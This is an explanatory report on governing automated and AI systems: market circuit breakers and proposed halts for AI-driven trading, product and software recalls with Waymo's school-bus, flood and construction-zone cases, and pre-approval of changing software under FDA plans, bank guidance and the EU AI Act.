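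On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, price bands paused trading in US securities more than 1,200 times. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Traders value a fund using the prices of the shares it holds. When some of those shares are not trading, traders have to partly guess the fund's value, and firms that would normally buy the fund hold back. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to halt the whole market.

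A similar problem can arise when one country halts trading and another does not. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) notes that US funds holding Korean shares can keep trading while the Seoul market is closed, and that the funds' prices may drift from the value of those shares.

Trading can also restart badly after a halt. In March 2020, some US exchanges automatically extended a reopening auction when the resulting price would have been too far from a reference price. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that trading in funds on those exchanges was less likely to pause again within half an hour than trading in funds without this protection. Different exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the gap, but Nasdaq, another exchange operator, has since adopted the same method.

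### The halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker operated four times in ten days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group gives these details:

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
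| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The S&P 500 fell further after every halt, but its decline never reached 13%. The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and second-to-second changes in quoted prices soon became smaller.

On three of the four days, these changes would probably have shrunk even without a halt, because trading had been open for less than six minutes and the first quarter of an hour is often the most volatile part of the day. The group generally reports in its analysis that volatility settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, but in its conclusions it compares volatility to the calm of January. The group's members and advisers also ran the exchanges or traded on them.

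The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, studied detailed trading data from the same days and found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts, because the fall had an obvious cause and there were still people willing to trade. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, quotes him as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. Nobody can observe those four days without the halts, so the evidence supports only the claim that they worked mechanically and did no obvious damage.

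### Why traders may sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling can bring it closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, call this the magnet effect and use a mathematical model to show how it can arise even among investors who do not panic.

In the model's 2017 version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, some investors are more optimistic about a share than others and borrow money to buy more of it. While the market is open, they can sell a little each time the price falls, which keeps their debts manageable. They cannot do this during a halt, so bad news could leave them owing more than their shares are worth. Before trading stops, they therefore have to sell whatever they bought with borrowed money, and the less optimistic investors will buy it only at a price that looks right to them.

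Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists value it at $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two values, weighted by each group's wealth. When a halt begins, the price must equal the pessimists' $90, however little they own. If pessimists own 10% of the wealth, the price falls by about $9, from $99 to $90. If they own half, it falls by only about $5, from $95 to $90. The halt therefore causes the most disruption when pessimists own a small share of the wealth.

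Investors can anticipate a trading halt, so the price starts to fall and swing more widely before it reaches the threshold that triggers the circuit breaker. A regulator who chose the threshold using price records from before the circuit breaker existed would underestimate how often it would halt trading.

The model leaves out many of the reasons for halting trading. The 2017 version assumes a market that otherwise works perfectly, without the missing buyers or doubtful data of the Flash Crash, so there is little for a halt to fix. Its halt also lasts until the end of the trading period, more like the US 20% rule than a 15-minute pause. The 2024 version concludes that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall.

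Trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 fits the model's predictions. As the market moved closer to a circuit-breaker threshold, prices swung more sharply, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. But prices usually become more volatile in a steep fall anyway, so this does not prove that the circuit breaker caused the changes.

There is also very little evidence from close to the threshold. In its 2021 report, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found only five days since price bands were introduced on which the S&P 500 fell 6% or more, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and turned back without a halt. On 16 March, it was down more than 7% one second after opening, so traders had almost no time during normal trading hours to sell ahead of the halt. It later came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold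 before turning back. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders tended to be less aggressive just before the halts. These findings are evidence against a strong magnet effect in the United States, but five days are too few to rule out a weaker one.

### Thresholds and the length of pauses

Defenders of circuit breakers attribute the bad cases to bad design. The first US version, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points. Its lower threshold was 250 points, which was then a fall of 12%. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher threshold of 350 points represented a fall of only 4.54%. SEC staff noted that the Dow had already fallen that far on 11 days since 1945. Like Citigroup's control on price moves, the threshold had gone out of date as the market changed. US exchanges switched to percentage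 thresholds in 1998.

China's market-wide circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. The market crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the whole trading session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

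The distance between thresholds varies widely among these cases:

| Market and date | First halt | Next threshold | Length of first halt | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | About 7% | 30 minutes | Crossed the next threshold in 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 15 minutes | Crossed the next threshold in 7 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 15 minutes | Never crossed the next threshold |
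| South Korea, 15 October 2026 | 8% | 15% | 20 minutes | Closed 7.6% down |

In 1997 and 2016, investors returning from the first halt knew that a further fall of two or three percentage points would close the market until the next day, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. The comparison exaggerates this effect, though, because a small gap between thresholds is easier to cross even when nobody is trying to sell before the next halt. For example, a market heading for an 8% fall will pass a threshold at 7% but not one at 13%.

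A longer halt gives people more time to check information and find buyers, but it also traps investors for longer, which gives them more reason to sell before it starts. US exchanges cut the first halt from an hour in 1988 to 30 minutes in 1996 and 15 minutes in 2012. They justified the 1996 cut by citing improvements in their technology for handling large imbalances between buyers and sellers.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) makes a theoretical case for well-chosen halts. Its model describes traders who sell only because they fear that buyers will soon be scarce, much as depositors may run on a healthy bank. A suitable circuit breaker can prevent such a run. The paper suggests one that is strictest when a run would do the most harm, instead of one that uses the same percentage every day.

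Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move more. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported South Korea's eighth halt on 29 July 2026, as investors sold chip makers over doubts about spending on AI. The October halt was the ninth of the year, according to 444's *Olyan eladási hullám indult az AI-t övező bizonytalanságok miatt* (2026), a Hungarian news report. South Korea's 8% threshold is wider than China's 5%, but nine halts in less than ten months suggest that it was tight for such a volatile market.

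Chen also advises regulators to look for direct signs of disorder and not rely on prices alone. CME's software did something similar in 2010, when it responded to a sudden price drop on a small volume of sales. A 7% fall over a morning of bad news may not require a halt, while a much smaller fall in half a second may show that buyers have left the market.

### Halts for AI-driven trading

The Bank of England is considering whether AI-driven trading needs a new kind of halt. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said the Bank's simulations could explore guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank has not yet proposed a rule. Her main concern is herding, in which AI agents react to the same event in similar ways and make a fall worse.

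The risk still seems to lie mostly in the future. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had found no use of AI agents on a scale that threatened the financial system, but warned that this could change rapidly. The Bank and the FCA are also using their AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and universities, to discuss how to govern such agents.

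Faster trading is hardest on halts that depend on people. In March 2020, CME staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing on a conference call that the stock market had halted. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. In the 15 seconds before the 2010 pause, E-mini prices fell 1.7%. At that pace, a market would fall nearly 7% in a minute, about enough to trigger the first market-wide halt.

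A halt could apply to automated trading alone. South Korea has such a rule, known as a sidecar, which pauses computer-driven trades linked to index futures while ordinary share trading continues. On 15 October 2026 a mechanism for slowing trading, probably the sidecar, took effect soon after the market opened, but the index still fell more than 8%. Stopping only automated trading can also remove buyers the market depends on. In the Flash Crash, automated firms supplied many of the buy orders as well as the sell orders, and share prices collapsed when they withdrew together. If AI agents become major buyers, stopping them all could have the same effect.

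*Project Logos* is meant to provide evidence about herding. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will manage investment portfolios alongside simpler programs that follow fixed rules. Researchers will compare how the two respond to information and constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. A BIS outline also includes tests of ways to influence the agents' behaviour. In June 2026, the BIS described the project as ongoing and gave no results. Because the project studies investment choices, it may provide more evidence about whether agents sell together than about whether a halt can stop them within milliseconds.

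### What a halt needs

To halt a market, someone must be able to stop trading everywhere in it. US shares trade on many exchanges, so after the Flash Crash CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and brief pauses across all of them. Common rules now make the exchanges halt together, and a shared data system notifies them when the S&P 500 crosses a threshold.

No authority can halt cryptocurrency trading on all exchanges at once. On 10 and 11 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, crypto exchanges forcibly closed leveraged positions, which are bets made largely with borrowed money. The total was widely reported at more than $19 billion. When a customer's losses grow too large, the exchange's software sells the position automatically, which lowers the price and can force other customers' positions to close. An exchange that halted alone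 would have left its customers unable to trade while prices kept moving elsewhere. Halting every exchange might have broken the cycle, but customers would still have owed the borrowed money, so some of the forced selling might only have been delayed until trading resumed.

The trigger must also be reliable. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group preferred an index to any single traded product because one product's price can jump for reasons unrelated to the wider market. In December 2020, a large S&P 500 fund rose from about $365 to $378 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. S&P calculates the index at three data centres, but the group still considered the index a single point of failure because no independent organisation produced a backup, which S&P said it intended to arrange. South Korea guards against momentary errors by requiring its stock index to stay below the threshold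 for one minute. That suits a fall lasting several hours, but the E-mini's worst 15 seconds would have been over before such a rule could take effect.

Finally, the halt itself must be safe. When a stock exchange halts trading, sellers keep their shares and buyers keep their money, and both can cancel orders while they wait. The halt still hurts some of them, especially those who need cash or have borrowed to invest, but most can wait 15 minutes. A payment network is harder to halt safely, because a halt long enough to investigate a fault could leave people unable to buy food or fuel.

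## Can faulty software be recalled like a faulty product?

A company can fix faulty software much faster than faulty goods, but it is harder to tell whether the fix has worked. In November 2025 Waymo took 13 days to update all 3,067 of its driverless cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. A recall that relies on owners to return a product takes far longer and usually misses many owners. A year later, US regulators were still asking whether Waymo's update had fixed the fault, because most of the incidents they knew of had happened after it.

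Recalls address faults that limits and halts don't fix. A kill switch can stop a system, but every unit with the same design still has the defect when it restarts.

### How a household recall works

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees more than 15,000 types of product in the United States. Makers can sell most of them without its approval, so it has to find out about hazards afterwards. The commission publishes injury statistics by product and hazard, collects complaints from consumers and does its own research (National Association of Attorneys General, 2021, *A Review of CPSC and NHTSA Safety Information Transparency and Recall Authority*).

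The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) also relies on companies to report themselves. A maker must inform the commission if it learns that a product breaks a safety rule, fails a voluntary standard that the commission relies on, or creates a substantial risk of serious injury or death. By law, it must report immediately, which the commission's regulations define as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

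CPSC staff then judge how serious the hazard is from the number of defective units and the likelihood and severity of injury. Because this takes time, the commission encourages companies to use its Fast Track programme, which skips the assessment if the company starts an acceptable recall within 20 business days of reporting. The maker and shops stop selling the product, and the company agrees a plan with the commission for telling the public and removing defective units from homes and warehouses. The company offers owners a repair, a replacement or a refund. In *RECALL-MM*, Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues (2025) compiled 6,874 CPSC recalls from 2000 to 2024, covering more than 546 million units, and found that refunds were a common remedy.

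The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has overseen about 275 recalls a year, and companies agreed to nearly all of them. From 2010 to 2020, the CPSC brought only six administrative cases to force a recall. Most such cases last more than a year, and one took almost seven.

Publicity can work faster, but the law limits how the CPSC uses it. Unless a product breaks a mandatory rule, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally requires the commission to give the maker 15 days' notice before naming the product, and the maker can ask a court to block the announcement. Fisher-Price began selling a sloping infant sleeper, the Rock 'n Play, in 2009, when no mandatory rule covered such products. The CPSC later learned of infant deaths, but at first it warned parents only about sloping sleepers in general. In April 2019 the magazine *Consumer Reports* accidentally received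 some of the commission's data and published an article about the deaths. The commission then named the product, and Fisher-Price recalled it the same day.

Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, told Congress that people die because of section 6(b). Nancy Nord, a former acting chairman, said that in her experience companies do not control what the agency says. Supporters of the section also argue that it protects companies' reputations from unfair damage. The Rock 'n Play case favours Kaye's view because the recall came within hours of the announcement.

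### How many recalled products get fixed

Most owners of household products do not respond to recalls. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 2017 that consumers had acted on recalls for about 6% of the recalled units they had bought. The true figure may be higher, because someone who throws away a recalled toaster has no reason to tell the maker. Even so, a recall mostly protects people who have not yet bought the product.

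Car recalls do better, partly because states register cars and makers can write to the owners. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, put the average repair rate at about three quarters in 2015. Schwartz and Adler (1984), in *Product Recalls*, report a lower rate for 1975 to 1979, when owners brought in an average of 50.1% of recalled vehicles.

The response to a recall depends on both the cost of the repair and whether the manufacturer can contact owners. When General Motors recalled more than 625,000 Corvairs with defective heaters in 1971, it refused to pay for the $200 repair, and only 7.6% of owners had it done. Many of the cars were by then worth less than $500, and the company's letter to owners denied that there was a defect. In another recall, Volkswagen notified only 220,000 of 3.7 million owners because its records of buyers did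 not go back far enough. Congress responded in 1974 by making repairs free and requiring manufacturers to notify every registered owner. The average response still fell from about 75% to around 50% in the following years, so free repairs and wider notification were not enough by themselves.

Recall completion rates measure how many of the affected units the maker reached. For a cracked wheel, this is close to measuring whether the recall worked, because a mechanic can see that the new wheel is sound. The 100% completion rate of Waymo's software recalls is much weaker evidence that the problem was fixed.

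### Three Waymo recalls

A car maker that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the recall. The table uses Waymo's three reports, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026), and NHTSA's replies to the second and third.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
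| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First incident listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Internal review | October 2025; decision to update on 30 October | 24 April | From 20 April; again on 19 May, 1 June and 8 June |
| Service restricted | No | 20 April | After the April review; again after 19 May |
| Software updated | 5–17 November | Final remedy still in development on 6 May | 16–29 June |
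| Decision to recall | 2 December | 24 April | 8 June |
| Recall reported to NHTSA | 10 December | 1 May | 12 June |

The school-bus fault came from a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted the movements of other road users. The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses, and after the update it sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September, through the same system that delivered the fix in November. An update can therefore spread a fault faster than a mechanical defect, which usually spreads only as fast as a factory can build cars.

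Waymo finished the update 56 days after the first known incident. Its cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025. At that rate, they drove roughly 16 million miles during the 56 days, though some had the fix for the last few days. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The flood recall began when an empty car detected water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down, but still drove in. Floodwater swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The construction-zone recall covered more than one kind of mistake. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes, because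 the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

### Restricting service while engineers work on a fix

A company that operates its own fleet can reduce the danger before it understands the fault, whereas the maker of a defective toaster can only ask people to unplug it. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo limited driving at times and in places where its cars were likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. It did this by changing the cars' maps and weather rules, without new driving software.

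A partial restriction works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. On 20 May, a month after the new limits, several Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta, and one passenger's car got stuck three times. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. The company then suspended service in Atlanta and five other cities, which removed the risk but left riders without its cars.

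Waymo did not restrict service after its robotaxis drove around stopped school buses. On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. on school days. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned to file a recall. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo refused to stop.

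Waymo's own figures give some support to its refusal. The company says its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. If that is right, and people drove themselves during those hours instead, a suspension could have led to more injuries than it prevented. But Waymo earns money from rides at those times, so a regulator or independent reviewer would be better placed to weigh the two risks.

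### What happened after the fixes

Waymo told the Austin district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since that letter, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

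The later violations are stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), further violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the district's total for the school year to 24. The NTSB lists another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

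At least one of these incidents, on 12 January, had a different cause, the remote worker's wrong answer. The November update stopped the software from prioritising traffic flow over waiting for a bus, but it could not have prevented a human mistake. A recall corrects the cause the maker has identified, but the behaviour the public cares about may have several causes.

Austin police told FOX 7 that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus did not get a second ticket that semester. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is harsh, since its software drives many cars and meets far more buses than any single person. Still, the comparison shows that people expect a fix to prevent repeat violations. Because all the cars share the same driving software, a fix that works should end the violations in all of them at once.

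On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

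The update may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Waymo finished installing it about 13 weeks into the Austin school year, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before the query. If the weekly rate of violations had fallen by 60%, slightly more than half would still have come after the update. Waymo's fleet also grew, which would raise the later count further. Outsiders cannot tell whether the update worked, because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which examined the filing.

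It is clearer that the construction-zone problem came back. Waymo's measures in April did not prevent the May incidents. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on Waymo's November filing. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating limits on 6 November, and three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

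Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November. On the 11th, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes and a separate one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Each recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

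Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling despite these failures, according to the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A fleet can have fewer crashes on ordinary roads and still need a recall because it handles a rare situation badly.

### How long a fix must run before it has proved itself

Simple probability shows how much evidence a fix needs. If violations happen independently at an average rate of *r* per week, the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is e^(−rt), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3.

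The Austin district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, or about 1.5 for each week of the school year. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of two weeks without a violation, so two such weeks after an update would be good evidence that it had some effect. Showing that the problem has nearly gone takes much longer. If the update had cut violations by 90%, to 0.15 a week, weeks without one would be common, and it would take 20 in a row to rule out a rate that high with the same confidence.

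The district's count rose from 19 to 24 in the next eight weeks, about five of which were school weeks. That is roughly one violation per school week, but five violations are too few to tell a modest improvement from none. Waymo's later record is better. There were about 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, so if its statement about citations is complete, it supports a reduction of around 90%. But changes made after the original recall would explain part of that reduction, and a car that passes a bus without a camera gets no citation.

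The method works less well for the other two recalls. Driving in a dry month doesn't show how a car handles floods. Construction-zone errors come in clusters, because one badly recognised closure can affect every car that reaches it. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three days, and counting them as 13 separate events would make a quiet summer look more reassuring than it was. For such faults, a company needs to test the software against many different closures and floods rather than only wait for reports from the road.

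### Filing the recall after the fix

Waymo reported the school-bus recall 23 days after it had updated the last car, and the recall for hand-directed traffic 13 days after it had finished that update. The gap was longer in an older case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), submitted in May 2025, covered software that predated a release made six months earlier, on 7 November 2024.

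Fixing a known fault before filing the recall is sensible, because delaying the fix for paperwork makes nobody safer. The recall then serves a different purpose from that of a toaster recall, which protects people by alerting them to the fault. A company that owns its fleet has no other owners to notify, so the recall mainly creates a public record.

That record is still useful because it commits the company to a description of the fault and a date for the remedy. A regulator can later compare both with what happened, as NHTSA did in its November 2026 query. Its letter on the construction-zone recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. In another letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to amend its flood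 report because it did not describe a final remedy.

NHTSA let the cars stay on the road while it waited. If it orders a recall, the maker can challenge the order in court and need not fix the defect while the case continues. California had more leverage because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate driverless cars there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that the freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Requiring that evidence first suits a fault that has persisted through several attempted fixes, because under the recall system the cars can keep driving while the regulator investigates whether the remedy worked.

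### Recalls of other AI systems

Companies have also withdrawn or restricted AI systems that don't control vehicles. In November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew it after three days because it invented papers and produced convincing but false articles. In 2023 the image-generation company Midjourney suspended its free trials after users made realistic fake pictures of public figures. It also blocked certain words, including "arrested", which prevents some fakes but also many harmless requests. Like Waymo's weather limits, a list of blocked words reduces the risk without correcting the model.

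The same year, Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks, and OpenAI blocked access there. The service returned after OpenAI met the authority's conditions, which included a clearer privacy notice and ways for people to exercise their data rights. As with California's freeway ban, the company had to satisfy a regulator before resuming. The conditions were easier to check, because an official can read a privacy notice but would need many tests to establish that a language model had stopped inventing sources.

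The EU's AI Act defines a recall broadly enough to include disabling a system, so the system doesn't have to be returned. It also lets authorities act against a high-risk system that meets every legal requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. That power would help with a fault like the school-bus one, which nobody had thought to cover in a technical standard.

These powers work best when the software runs on the company's own computers, as ChatGPT does, because the company can change or disable it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make them install it. It may not even know who they are, much like Volkswagen with its missing owners.

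## How can a system be approved when its software keeps changing?

A regulator can approve some changes in advance if the maker can specify what will change and how it will test each new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Tests still miss faults, so a maker also needs to run each update with a limited number of users for a while before releasing it to everyone. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed.

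### Who checks a system before use

| Type of check | Who decides that the system is ready | Examples | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | A regulator or another independent body | Aircraft, many medical devices | A significant change usually needs new approval |
| Maker's declaration | The maker, against a published standard | Many consumer goods, US cars | The maker checks that its declaration still holds |
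| Internal validation | Experts within the firm | Bank models | The firm decides how much to check again |

A company that judges its own product has a commercial reason to pass it. Williams and Scurrell (2026) make this argument about AI developers in *The Watchtower Imperative*, and note that aviation authorities do not accept a manufacturer's own word. But an outside body approves a particular version, and a later update may introduce a fault. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, was introduced by a software release when its cars were already carrying passengers.

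Approval can also require less evidence than the word suggests. Most AI medical devices in the United States go through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A paper from August 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, notes that this route does not require the maker to run a new study showing that the device works in clinical use. A new device can therefore be cleared because it resembles an older one that had little evidence behind it.

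### How banks check their own models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued that April with two other US bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

Validating a model includes examining its design and comparing its estimates with what later happens. If a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If it sees 300, it has good reason to adjust the model, but the comparison has taken a year.

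Banks generally validate a model before first using it. The guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to start earlier, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in that case. The people who validate the model need enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

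The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory. Knight Capital's order router appears to have been fixed-rule software of this kind. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely and leave both its AI agents and its order-routing software unvalidated.

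One of the three agencies has since addressed AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers what an agent may do, when a person should approve its actions, and how a bank would suspend it or reverse the harm. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners can ask about an agent's controls, but the framework sets no test that an agent must pass before a bank uses it.

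### Approving changes in advance

A maker of an approved medical device generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model on new data can be such a change. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise an optional predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA announced its first final guidance on these plans for AI on 4 December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025.

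As the FDA set it out in the first final version, a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often it expects to make changes, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance.
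- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

To update the model, the maker collects new data and keeps the test cases away from the people who train it, because otherwise the model could score well by fitting those cases. If the new version meets the pass mark, the maker updates the device's labelling, tells users what has changed and records the evidence. The plan should also cover monitoring after release and, where suitable, a way to return to the previous version.

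If the new version fails the test, the plan does not permit its release. A maker that departs from the plan will probably need new authorisation, and the FDA can seek to seize the devices or get a court order against their sale.

The agency gives hypothetical examples of where the boundary lies. The first two rows below come from its guidance, and the last comes from a January 2025 FDA presentation.

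| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with detection within an agreed margin of the original | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
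| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | Use with a different dosing schedule for the drug |

The monitor needs new approval for its prediction feature even though the retrained model detects instability as well as before. The original plan contained no method for testing predictions, so nobody has agreed what result would be good enough.

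In the FDA's example, the maker compares each new version with the original device, which keeps small losses from adding up. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of cases and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. Detection should then never fall below 88%. If the maker instead compared each version with the one before, five updates could each pass the test and together lower detection to 80%.

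Such a test needs about 610 cases of instability for the maker to be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above 88%, assuming the new version also detects 90% of the test cases. A large hospital network might collect that many in a reasonable time, but a company that updates its software every day could not repeat the test with fresh cases for each version.

A plan works best for a narrow task with known right answers. Replacing the language model inside an AI agent could alter its behaviour on every task, which is hard to fit into a short list of specific changes. Plans also depend on makers monitoring their devices after release. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for this monitoring.

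### The EU's checks on high-risk AI

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that keeps learning does not require a new assessment if the maker described it in the original one. Other substantial changes do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, in areas such as employment, essential services and law enforcement.

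Makers can assess most of these systems themselves. AI in a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's usual procedure.

The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

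### What recalls reveal about approval

If checks before sale work, devices with better evidence should have fewer recalls. Two studies of AI medical devices in the United States partly support this.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

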